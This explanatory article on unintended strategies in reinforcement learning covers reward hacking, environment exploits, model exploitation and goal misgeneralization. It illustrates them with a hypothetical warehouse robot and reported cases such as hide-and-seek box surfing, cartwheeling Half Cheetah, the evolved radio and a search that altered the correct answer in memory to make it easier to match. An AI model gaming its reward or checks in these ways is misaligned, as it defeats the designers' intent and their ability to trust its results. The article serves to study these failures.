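# Unintended strategies in reinforcement learning when the environment's dynamics are not fully known

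## What does a reinforcement learning agent know about its environment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, such as a board game or a real or simulated warehouse, and after each action receives a number, the reward, as a measure of how well it is doing. The training procedure makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely, without anyone showing the agent the correct action. Engineers have used the method to build programs that beat the best human players at Go and poker, to control robots and to fine-tune chatbots.

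Reinforcement learning agents often find behaviour that earns a high reward but that their designers did not want. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it.

In the Lego case, the physics worked as expected and the problem was the reward. Other cases depend on how the environment works, which the agent usually has to discover and the designer may only partly know. Sometimes the agent's ignorance is the cause. In other cases, the agent had accurate information about the environment and the designer did not, so teaching the agent more physics would not help. Distinguishing these cases requires a few definitions.

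### A robot, a box and a wall

For example, a simulated robot might have to carry a box to a marked loading bay behind a wall, going around the wall's one open end. The simulator is flawed because it checks for collisions only at fixed moments. A fast object can be in front of the wall at one check and behind it at the next, so a box thrown hard enough goes straight through.

The state is a full description of the situation at one moment, here the positions and speeds of the robot and the box. An action is something the robot can do next: step, turn, grip or throw. The transition dynamics, written p(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. They are the simulator's "physics", and they include the flaw that lets a hard-thrown box pass through the wall. The reward is 1 when the box comes to rest in the bay, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other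 step.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions; Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. Training tries to find a policy with a high return, the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. The agent takes into account roughly the next 1/(1−γ) steps, a number called the effective horizon. With γ = 0.95, the effective horizon is 20 steps.

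Suppose the robot delivers the box after 20 steps if it walks around the wall and after 5 if it throws the box. The walk has a return of 0.95²⁰, about 0.36, and the throw has a return of 0.95⁵, about 0.77. The value of a state is the agent's expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. Halfway around the wall, the robot has received no reward, but the value of its state has risen to 0.95¹⁰, about 0.60, because the bay is only ten steps away.

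These definitions do not include the designer's intention. The designer wanted the box to go around the wall, but rewarded getting it into the bay, with a higher reward for getting it there sooner. The throw therefore earns more than twice as much reward as the walk.

### What the agent learns, and what nobody tells it

Someone who knew the dynamics and the reward function exactly could compute the best policy for a small enough problem without trial and error. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) presents reinforcement learning as the way to proceed without that knowledge. The agent sees a stream of samples, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It does not normally see the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) or the reward formula, and it has no access to what the designer intended.

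A model-free agent learns which actions pay without learning to predict the environment. Q-learning, a classic algorithm of this kind, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows each action in each state, and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is a small step size, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The update uses the observed next state and does not require the transition probabilities. After enough lucky throws, the estimate for "throw hard at the wall" is high, but the agent need not represent why the throw works.

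Policy-gradient methods, the other large model-free family, adjust the parameters θ of a policy directly, and there the dynamics drop out by algebra. The logarithm of the probability of a whole episode is

log p(s₀) + Σ log p(s′ | s, a) + Σ log π(a | s)

with the sums running over the steps of the episode. Only the last sum depends on θ. When Gammelli and colleagues take the derivative with respect to θ, the terms for the starting state and for the physics vanish, and what remains is an instruction to raise the probability of actions in episodes with high returns. The wall influences learning only through the episodes that happen to occur and what they pay.

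"Model-free" describes the training algorithm and is only a limited guide to what the network learns. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. It found plans in the agent's internal activity and confirmed that they had a causal effect on its moves. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) cites similar reports of map-like representations in navigation agents. A model-free agent can therefore learn a good deal about its environment, but it lacks a separate component, built to make predictions, that an engineer could check against the facts.

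A model-based agent has a component that predicts the environment's next state. In the simplest scheme, the agent collects samples and fits a predictor that minimises the squared difference between predicted and actual next states. It then runs candidate plans through the predictor and takes the one with the highest predicted return. This approach may need far less experience than learning without a model. OpenAI's *Part 2*, a 2018 introduction to the field's algorithms, gives AlphaZero as a famous example of planning with a model. AlphaZero had the rules of its board games from the start. Most agents have no exact model to plan with and must learn one from experience, and a learned model has errors, particularly where data were thin. Gammelli and colleagues warn that these errors do not cancel out in planning. A search over many plans tends to pick those whose predicted returns the errors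 have inflated.

### Three versions of the same failure

The box can now go wrong in three ways that look similar from outside and have different causes.

Suppose first that the programmers have repaired the wall so that it stops everything. A model-based agent has hardly ever thrown a box at the wall during data collection, and its learned model gives the box a 60 per cent chance of getting through. The predicted return of throwing is 0.6 × 0.77, or about 0.46, which is higher than the 0.36 for walking. Any predicted chance above about 46 per cent would lead to the same choice. The agent throws the box, which bounces off, and the return is zero because the agent's prediction was wrong.

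With the flaw restored, an agent of either kind correctly finds that throwing yields 0.77. The designer is the one who lacks knowledge, having assumed that walls stop boxes. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute the fault to false assumptions about the simulator's physics, often about details the designer never considered. A human player might respect a wall out of common sense, but *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) observes that the only constraints on an agent are the ones somebody has implemented. Its collection includes hide-and-seek agents that exploited a physics engine in much this way.

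In the last version, the wall is solid and the agent predicts its environment perfectly. But the bay was behind the wall in every training episode, so the rewards fit two descriptions equally well, "box in the bay" and "box behind the wall". After training, somebody moves the bay to the near side. The robot carries the box past the bay and around the wall, then sets it down on bare floor. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) supplies the usual name for this failure, in which the agent keeps its skills under changed conditions but pursues the wrong goal. The training episodes could not show whether the reward depended on the bay or on the far side of the wall, however closely they were studied.

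Most unintended strategies can be sorted by asking whether the agent would keep using them if it knew the true dynamics, meaning those of the environment in which the reward counts. The agent with the faulty model would stop throwing if it learned that the wall is solid. The agent in the flawed simulator would start throwing sooner if it learned exactly how the simulator works. The robot that walks past the bay already knows where the box will end up, so it would carry on as before.

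If an unintended strategy would disappear once the agent fully knew its environment, the agent needs better predictions, or more caution where its predictions are poor. If the strategy would remain, it helps to ask whether it earned more reward in training than the intended behaviour. The throw through the flawed wall earned more, so somebody has to repair the simulator or change the reward. Carrying the box behind the wall earned the same reward as the intended behaviour, because in training the two were the same behaviour. The agent then needs evidence that tells them apart, such as episodes with the bay in other places.

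An agent trained without knowledge of the physics therefore does not necessarily misbehave because of that ignorance. Most reinforcement learning agents start out ignorant of the dynamics, including the one in the flawed simulator. By the time that agent threw the box reliably, it had learned the relevant fact about the wall, which its designer had not. More knowledge can even make the behavior worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that a better transition model would probably reduce incompetent failures, but if the agent plans with a biased estimate of the reward, the better model also lets it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

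Current practice suggests that there is a lot designers don't know about their own environments. *Avalon-M1* (2026), an account of a large training run whose environments included programming tasks, reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. In SWE-Gym, a public set of such tasks, the project's version history contained the finished solution, and an agent that copied it would have understood its environment well. Some of the 305 fixes were for tasks that were merely broken, such as those with empty problem statements, so the figure overstates the number of exploits. But the developers had audited the environments before training began, and they still found many of the faults only once capable agents were working in them.

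The test requires specifying which environment counts. If the policy is moved from the flawed simulator to a real warehouse, the robot throws its box at a real wall. Compared with the warehouse, the simulator was a wrong model, written by programmers rather than learned by the agent, and the agent would abandon the strategy if it knew how real walls behave.

### Exploits, wrong models and wrong rewards

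Three terms cover most of this ground, and their meanings overlap at the edges. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) offers a compact way to see the difference between two of them. The expected return of a policy π is a sum over all pairs of state and action:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

A policy's expected return is the sum of R × F over all states and actions, where R is the reward and F is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. F depends on the environment's dynamics, but R does not. Model exploitation is choosing behaviour that looks good only because the model used to calculate F is wrong. Reward hacking is scoring well on the stated R while doing badly by the reward the designer intended. Both rank a worse policy above a better one, model exploitation because of an error in F and reward hacking because of an error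 in R.

An environment exploit is an unintended strategy that relies on a flaw or omission in the training environment, such as the wall that boxes can pass through. If the simulator represents a warehouse, F is wrong. If the simulator is the entire environment, F is right, and the only possible error is that R does not penalise moving boxes through walls.

Dharna and colleagues accept that the line between flawed rewards and weaknesses of the environment is fuzzy, and they classify each case by how it was fixed. In one case, researchers trained agents to command small armies in the strategy game StarCraft II. Returns rose, but when the researchers watched the play, they saw that the agents had learned to leave the area in which they had control. The game's built-in program then took over and fought the battle for them. The researchers fixed this by changing the logic for the area's boundary,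 so the case counts as a weakness of the environment. If they had penalised the agents for leaving, Dharna and colleagues would have classified the same behaviour as a case of flawed rewards.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise lists reward hacking, simulator bugs and errors in what the agent observes as separate faults. This seems right for practical purposes, since an engineer has to look in the right place to find the error. Krakovna and colleagues use a broader term, "specification gaming". They count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so the term covers both the porous wall and the flipped Lego block.

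### Incompetence and welcome surprises

A robot that drops the box or gets stuck in a corner has failed to find a strategy, rather than found an unintended one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) distinguishes the two by capability. The agent must be able to achieve the intended goal while its behaviour fits some other goal, or else the failure is one of capability. Model exploitation is hard to classify this way, because an agent that throws a box at a solid wall fails by its designers' standards and by its own reward. It still belongs with the unintended strategies, because the agent had to rely on the return its model predicted, and the throw was the best plan by that measure.

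Some strategies that nobody planned still do what the designers intended. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played the professional Lee Sedol, and its move 37 in the second game broke with what players learn from childhood. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, recalls in an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues that players are taught to make this kind of move on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made it on the fifth, and some onlookers suspected an operator error. The move helped AlphaGo win the game. The designers had not foreseen it, but they wanted a program that wins at Go, and they rewarded AlphaGo for winning. The move also didn't exploit a flaw in the environment, such as a wall that an agent can pass through, because the rules of Go have no such flaw.

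Krakovna and colleagues place move 37 and the flipped Lego block at opposite ends of one spectrum and concede that there is no objective way to divide it. Where a behaviour falls on the spectrum can also depend on what the researcher wants. The throw through the wall is a good result for a researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a given return, but a fault for one who wants boxes carried around walls.

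## Why does trial and error find strategies nobody planned?

A model-free agent starts training with a nearly random policy. The warehouse robot turns on the spot, drops the box, bumps into the wall and occasionally throws something. Almost every episode ends with a return of zero. Eventually the robot throws the box so hard that it passes through the wall between two collision checks and comes to rest in the bay, and the agent receives a reward of 1.

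The training procedure then raises the probability of the actions that preceded the reward. A single episode does not show which of them mattered, so if the robot happened to spin round before throwing, spinning becomes more likely too. Over later episodes, throwing without spinning delivers the box sooner and earns a slightly higher return, so the robot gradually stops spinning but keeps throwing. As it throws more often, it has more chances to find a better angle or speed, which the procedure then reinforces.

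A small calculation shows how the process builds on itself. Suppose the robot can already do both things and only has to choose, throwing with probability p and walking otherwise. In the simplest policy-gradient method, a single parameter θ, the log-odds of throwing, controls the choice. An average episode pushes θ upwards in proportion to

p(1 − p)(G_throw − G_walk)

The returns are 0.77 and 0.36, so the last factor is 0.41. If the robot throws in one episode out of a hundred, the push is about 0.004. If it throws in half of them, the push is about 0.10, roughly 25 times as strong. A strategy that has a higher return but rarely occurs therefore becomes more common slowly for a long time and then takes over quickly. If p is exactly zero, there is no push, however high the return from throwing.

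The reward expression has no term for walls, or for whether throwing is a proper way to deliver a box. A person with the same job would not start by throwing the box at the wall, because people know that walls are solid and that boxes may hold something fragile. The agent starts without knowing either. Only three things can keep an action out of its behaviour: the programmers left it off the list of possible actions, the dynamics stop it from working, or something else earns more reward. A belief that an action is impossible or improper has no effect on training until somebody builds it into the action list, the dynamics or the reward. Designers often fail to do so because they have never had to spell such things out for people.

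### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI describe an experiment in which two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek in a square arena with movable boxes, ramps and walls. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, each team has one to three agents, a game lasts 240 moves, and the seekers stand still for the first 96 so that the hiders can prepare. After that, the hiders receive +1 while all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, but OpenAI gave them no reward for touching anything.

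The teams trained against each other, so every successful tactic on one side changed what paid on the other. The technology site Packt Hub and Quanta Magazine report nearly the same timeline:

| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 million | Hiders barricade themselves behind boxes and walls |
| 100 million | Seekers push ramps against the barricades and climb in |
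| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers ride around on top of boxes |
| 458 million | Hiders lock the boxes before building a shelter |

The first four stages did not surprise the researchers, who suspected after 110 million games that the agents had finished learning. About 270 million games later, the seekers began "box surfing". A seeker would move a box next to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, where it could look over the walls. Baker told Quanta Magazine that nobody had expected this.

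A person standing on a box cannot slide it across the floor by pulling at it, because there is nothing outside the box to push against. In OpenAI's environment, however, an agent moves by applying a force directly to itself, even when it is not touching the ground. It can also hold a box while standing on it, so the force moves both of them. The programmers chose this way of moving the agents without thinking through what it allowed. The opposing team eventually stopped the tactic by locking the boxes first.

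The hiders found a different kind of flaw, in how the physics engine handles contact between objects. They could force a ramp through the wall, out of the seekers' reach, by pushing it into a corner of the arena at just the right angle. Quanta Magazine had described the simulator as one that prevented impossibilities such as agents walking through walls. The seekers learned that they could launch themselves into the air by running at a ramp from the right angle.

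In early versions of OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, the arena had no boundary. Some hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. This satisfied the reward exactly, since nobody could see them, but the designers had assumed the game would stay in one place. OpenAI fixed the problem by enclosing the play area and adding a penalty for going too far outside it.

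OpenAI presented box surfing as one of six stages of progress rather than a fault, and wrote of strategies "some of which we did not know our environment supported". It also reported that agents trained with the two smallest batch sizes, meaning the amount of experience used for each update, never reached the ramp-locking stage in the games allotted to them. A team with less computing power could have stopped training at that point and concluded that its environment was sound.

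### Limits that turned out to matter

Programmers sometimes restrict an agent's behaviour without thinking of it as a restriction. In one standard test, a simulated, roughly human-shaped robot has to walk forward as fast as it can, and the episode ends if its torso drops below a set height. This cut-off saves computing time. It also makes learning easier, because without it, ten seconds of good walking followed by a long time thrashing on the floor would look like bad walking.

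Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed the height limit to see what would happen. They wanted variety more than speed, and they used an algorithm that rewards behaviour it has not produced before. They sorted the robot's gaits by the share of time each foot spent on the ground. They told Dharna and colleagues that the robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Each foot touched the ground almost none of the time, which had seemed impossible because a walker has to put its feet down.

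Nothing in this account suggests an error in the physics, although Dharna and colleagues group the case with simulator bugs. A body can slide on its hips, but the height limit, which was there to save time, had also prevented this, and restoring it would do so again. The reward for novelty also pushed this search towards odd gaits more strongly than an ordinary reward for speed would have. Another algorithm that searches for variety had earlier produced a similar result, in which a six-legged robot flipped onto its back and moved without putting its feet on the ground.

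The StarCraft II agents broke a different limit when they left their area of control and the game's built-in program fought for them. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the experiments gave no extra rewards for intermediate progress, so no bonus for each hit could have led the agents astray. Winning as intended requires several separately controlled units to learn precise manoeuvres and coordinate them. Leaving the area only requires walking in one direction for long enough, which units moving at random will sometimes do, so the unintended strategy started with a much larger p in the calculation above.

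### A planner that broke its simulator

An agent that plans with a learned model can also find flaws in a simulator, provided that the model is accurate enough to include them. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) worked with a planner called PETS, which uses several neural networks as its model and makes a new plan after carrying out only the beginning of the last one. Planners of this kind have dozens of settings, such as how far ahead to plan and how fast the networks learn. Experts usually adjust these settings by hand, but Zhang and colleagues automated the process.

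One of the test tasks was Half Cheetah, a simulated animal that has to run to the right as fast as possible. The simulation uses MuJoCo, the physics engine that OpenAI also used for hide-and-seek. With the best automatically chosen settings, the planner's return was about ten times what it had achieved with hand-tuned ones. The Cheetah had switched from running to continuous cartwheels, which built up far more speed. In some runs it moved so fast that the numbers became too large for the simulator to handle, and the program stopped with an error. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the log, which contains the warning "The simulation is unstable".

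The experiments also show how much the result depended on tolerating failure during training. To prevent setbacks, one of the tuning methods went back to an earlier saved version of an agent whenever its performance dropped sharply. When Zhang and colleagues used this method to adjust the planning settings, the Cheetah learned to run fast, as the task's designers had intended, instead of learning to roll. Most agents scored around 10,000, against about 50,000 for the best cartwheeling group in a related experiment. Their explanation is that a cartwheel starts out as a stumble, which lowers the score at first, so the method discarded the agents that fell over before any of them could turn a fall into a roll.

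The cartwheels earned their score in MuJoCo itself, whereas an agent trained on a learned model of the game Doom relied on the model's mistakes and would have failed in the real game. The planner's model was good enough to make the cartwheels work, but the designers did not know that the simulator allowed unlimited speed. Lambert and colleagues concluded that the benchmark was close to exhausted and called for new simulators and tasks rather than proposing a patch. They also criticised their own field for treating MuJoCo scores as a stand-in for real-world performance.

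### Does the real world have bugs?

A sceptic could object that these examples result from faulty software. No one can push a real ramp through a solid wall, and no real animal can run so fast that its speed is no longer a valid number. On this view, engineers who work with real machines have little to learn from these examples.

The objection is partly correct. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the Half Cheetah work, writes in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* that the difference between simulators and reality prevents some of the most exploitative behaviour. A physical agent also gets far fewer attempts than a simulated one, because bodies move far more slowly than computers calculate. At one attempt a minute, a single robot would need more than 700 years to make the 380 million attempts that preceded box surfing. A strategy that starts out very rare may therefore never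 occur often enough for training to reinforce it.

Krakovna and colleagues also consider the objection, and reply that the underlying problem is a failure of abstraction rather than the bug itself. The designer worked with a simplified picture of the environment that was wrong somewhere, and the agent's behaviour exploited the difference. People can also have wrong pictures of real systems. The paper's example is a traffic management system whose designers assume that the routing software has no bugs or security holes. The argument seems right, but the traffic system is hypothetical, so the example doesn't show that such failures actually occur outside simulators, only that they are possible.

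*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment with physical circuits. The researchers wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, to run at 25,000 cycles per second. A computer connected transistors through a board of programmable switches and tested each arrangement. The researchers left out capacitors, which usually set the frequency, to force an unusual solution. An arrangement earned points for producing any signal, for coming close to the target frequency and for keeping it steady.

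One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but the researchers saw on an oscilloscope that its output frequency was jumping about. The circuit was using the metal tracks on the board as an aerial and amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, rather than oscillating itself. The scoring procedure looked at only two thousandths of a second at a time, and the signal seemed steady over so short an interval. The scoring was partly at fault, since it rewarded amplified noise, but the strategy also needed the nearby computers, which nobody had thought of as part of the experiment.

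The objection is backwards in this case. A simulator contains only what people program into it, and hardly anyone simulating a circuit would have included the radio emissions of the office equipment. In a passage quoted in FoAM's *adaptive machines*, Bird and Layzell argue that only unconstrained physical systems in real environments can construct new sensors of this kind. They emphasise that their components had no fixed roles and responded to a wide range of influences. Bird and his co-authors later added that the behaviour was possible only because they had relaxed many conventional engineering constraints.

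The radio is also limited as evidence about reinforcement learning because its circuit came from an evolutionary search. An evolutionary search keeps a population of designs, scores each one as a whole, and makes the next generation from altered copies of the best. It does not learn which action to take in each state or estimate future reward. However, both methods repeat a cycle of random variation and selection by score, and this cycle produces unplanned strategies. Baker made the same comparison in Quanta Magazine, likening a newly learned skill to a beneficial mutation that the agents keep, though he added that his team was not "doing evolution". The radio is therefore good evidence that a physical environment has usable features its designers overlooked, and that a search can find them without using any knowledge of electronics, but it is weaker evidence about how often a reinforcement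 learning agent would do the same with a robot.

Reinforcement learning has produced at least one comparable case on a real machine, a tokamak, which is an experimental fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold hot plasma in place. Martin Riedmiller, who helped lead the project, describes the case in an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues. The controller kept the plasma stable by using coils that the machine's builders had installed for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the equipment. The physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center were surprised that this worked at all, and asked the team not to do it again in case something broke. The team removed those coils from the available actions and retrained the controller, which then controlled the plasma without the strain.

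Riedmiller says that a human engineer would have known better and that the controller lacked that knowledge. But if the reward covered only the plasma, knowing about the strain would not have changed the controller's behaviour unless the damage eventually reduced its reward. The engineers knew about the strain, but neither the reward nor the list of actions reflected this. The strategy worked on the actual reactor, so a simulator bug is not needed to explain it.

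The objection is weakest for software. Interconnects notes that when an agent works with computer systems, the simulation is the real environment, and feedback arrives within moments. FunSearch, another evolutionary search, is a Google DeepMind system that looks for new mathematical results. A language model writes and revises short programs, and an automatic checker scores them. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that the search once found the correct answer in a real computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match.

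### How common are these strategies?

Several of these accounts come from *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna and colleagues' collection of 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are first-hand accounts that nobody had documented before. The others come from interviews and publications, with further details from the researchers in some cases. The collection mostly leaves out tests staged to see whether a system would misbehave, so most of the strategies turned up in projects with other aims. The people who found them could often explain the cause and the fix.

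Nobody can work out how often agents find unintended strategies from such a collection, because the cases were chosen for being striking and there was no count of the training runs in which nothing odd happened. Exploits that nobody noticed are also missing, which biases the collection in the opposite direction. Foerster's team found theirs only by watching the battles. Dharna and colleagues nevertheless call creativity and mischief "the rule and not the exception" for AI agents, which is more than 26 selected stories can establish. The stories do support the narrower claim that when different algorithms arrive at similar tricks, as with the two robots that moved without using their feet, the tricks probably come from the task and the environment rather than from a quirk of one algorithm.

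The frequency of even a single exploit depends on what one counts. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders who ran away with a wall would always win. Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's findings, reports that hiders learned to run away endlessly only "in rare cases". Both can be true if the strategy appears in few training runs but wins every game in those runs. OpenAI, drawing on its experience of building an environment, says that agents exploit their environment "quite often", but gives no figure. To measure the frequency, researchers would have to choose a set of environments in advance, count every run, and inspect the agents' behaviour even where the returns looked normal.

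## What happens when an agent plans with a wrong model of the world?

Box surfing and the Cheetah's cartwheels worked in the simulators that produced them, but an agent that plans with a learned model can settle on a strategy that has never worked anywhere. The warehouse robot settled on such a strategy when its model predicted a 60 per cent chance that a thrown box would get through a solid wall.

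A planner that searches for the highest predicted return favours plans that its model overrates, even if the model's errors do not lean towards optimism. The more plans it compares, the more likely it is to find one that the model badly overrates.

### Why the winning plan disappoints

Suppose that ten plans each have a true return of 0. The model's predictions are right on average, but each has its own random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the predictions fall between −1 and 1. The web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the average value of the highest prediction as 1.54 for ten plans and 2.51 for a hundred. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives about 3.24 for a thousand. A planner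 that chooses the highest-rated of a thousand such plans therefore expects a return of more than 3 on average and gets 0, although the model does not generally overrate plans.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect for business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the chosen project should be expected to disappoint even if the estimates are unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the plan with the highest prediction A and the plan that is truly best B, and write V for a predicted value and μ for a true one. A's prediction is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most as high as B's, so

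V(A) − μ(A) ≥ V(B) − μ(B)

The right-hand side is zero on average, because the predictions are unbiased and the choice of B does not depend on them. The left-hand side, the amount by which the model overestimates the winner, is therefore at least zero on average. The proof does not require the errors to be normally distributed or independent.

The effect shrinks when the plans differ a lot in true value, because the best plan then usually ranks first even without a favorable error in its estimate. With three options of equal value, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, and if they are two apart, it is 0.21. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their own paper, which had printed smaller ones because of a simulation error. Errors that all the plans share also matter less. If a model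 overestimates the friction of the warehouse floor, the predicted returns of all the walking plans fall together, and their order may not change.

Model errors lead to worse behaviour when the planner chooses an overrated bad plan over a good one. If all the plans are equally good, the planner is only wrong about the return it will get. Suppose the warehouse robot's model correctly predicts a return of 0.36 for the walk, because the robot has walked around the wall many times. Every way of throwing the box at the repaired wall is worth 0, but the model's prediction for each throw has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the planner considers ten throws, there is about a 31 per cent chance that at least one is predicted to return more than the walk. If it considers 100, the chance rises to more than 97 per cent. The extra search makes the robot's behaviour worse even though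 the model is just as accurate.

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured what happens when simulated robots search harder. Their planner started from a policy that imitated recorded behaviour, generated 256 random variations on its plan, scored them, and averaged them, weighting higher scores more. To make it search harder, they increased the weight on the top scores. In most of the experiments, the planner had the true dynamics, and the errors were in a reward model trained on comparisons between pairs of clips. The results are therefore evidence about the effects of selecting high-scoring plans, not about the effects of planning with wrong dynamics.

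On Half Cheetah, harder search cut the true return from 480 to 262 when the planner used the learned reward, but raised it from 884 to 980 when the planner used the true reward. In another task, a robot arm had to open a drawer, and its reward model was trained on one researcher's comparisons of 300 pairs of clips. The arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs with the gentlest search and in none of 20 with hard search. Across the main experiments, the reward models agreed with 75 to 97 per cent of the comparisons held back for testing, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

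A more sophisticated search method does not always exploit a model's errors more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that sample plans at random with planners that use gradients to adjust a plan and raise its predicted return. The predicted return was about 2 higher than the actual return for every planner. This gap came from the planners' value estimate, which its training method deliberately pushes upwards, as well as from selecting plans with high predicted returns.

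### Longer plans and unfamiliar states

The selection effect is worse for an agent than for an analyst choosing between projects, partly because the agent's model predicts a plan's outcome step by step. Each prediction starts from the one before, so errors accumulate. Suppose each step adds 1 millimetre of error to the box's predicted position and increases the existing error by 10 per cent. The predicted box is 6 millimetres from the real one after 5 steps, about 57 millimetres after 20, and more than a metre after 50.

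Contact between objects can make prediction errors grow faster. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a set of lessons from robotics research, warns that the predicted and real paths can quickly diverge after a contact, even if the error in each step is small. A box that just misses the end of the wall may land in the bay, while one that clips the corner spins off somewhere else. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from recorded data, notes that shorter predictions should contain much less error. But they also leave out later events, such as where the box lands if the prediction stops while it is in the air.

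The other problem is that planning leads away from the data. The warehouse robot's model was trained on many examples of walking and few of throwing, so its predictions are reliable only for what the robot already does. Because the planner is meant to find something better than the recorded behaviour, it depends most on the model's unreliable predictions about other actions.

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that when a policy trains inside a world model, errors compound along the paths the policy chooses. Collecting more data once, before training, does not fully solve this problem, because the policy keeps changing and a fixed model fails most often in the states that the changed policy visits.

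A model-free agent in the real warehouse would correct this mistake by trial and error, because throws that earn nothing would become less likely. An agent that learns only from its model can't correct itself this way, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* observes. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) called the result "planner overfitting", because the plan fits the model's errors much as an overfitted statistical model fits the noise in its data. "Model exploitation" became the more common name after an experiment with the video game Doom.

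### The monsters that never fired

In the Doom experiment in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the other end of a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games in which the agent moved at random. One neural network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. Another learned to predict, from the agent's action, the next set of numbers and whether the agent would die. Together the networks formed a playable imitation of the game, and the agent trained entirely inside it. As with the radio circuit, the training method was an evolutionary search, which here scored each candidate by how long it survived in the imitation.

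In early runs, the agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some games. If a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that extinguished it. Movement has no such effect in the real game, but in the simulation the agent's movements were inputs to the network that predicted the monsters, and certain sequences led it to predict no fireballs. The agent could also read the network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

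They made the trick harder by adding randomness. The network does not predict a single next picture. It gives probabilities for several different continuations, and the imitation game draws one of them. A setting called the temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely one. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and then tested each in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
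|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random movement | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier result | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent performed almost perfectly inside the model but no better than random movement in the real game. The model rarely generated a continuation in which a monster fired, whatever the agent did. The agent could therefore succeed there without a clever exploit, and it had no reason to learn to dodge.

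Around a temperature of 1, fireballs did appear. Randomness also helped by varying the sequence of pictures from game to game, which defeats tricks that rely on one exact sequence. Dodging still works because it depends on where the fireball is rather than on how the network will respond. At 1.15, the imitation was harder than the real game, and the agent scored higher in reality than in training. At 1.30, it was so hard that the agent learned less, although its results also varied less.

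The added randomness made the model's errors harder for the agent to exploit reliably, but it did not correct them, and the model still could not keep track of how many monsters were in the room. Finding the best temperature also required playing the real game, because the agent scored highest inside the model at the temperature that worked worst in the real game.

### A box that jumped into a robot's hand

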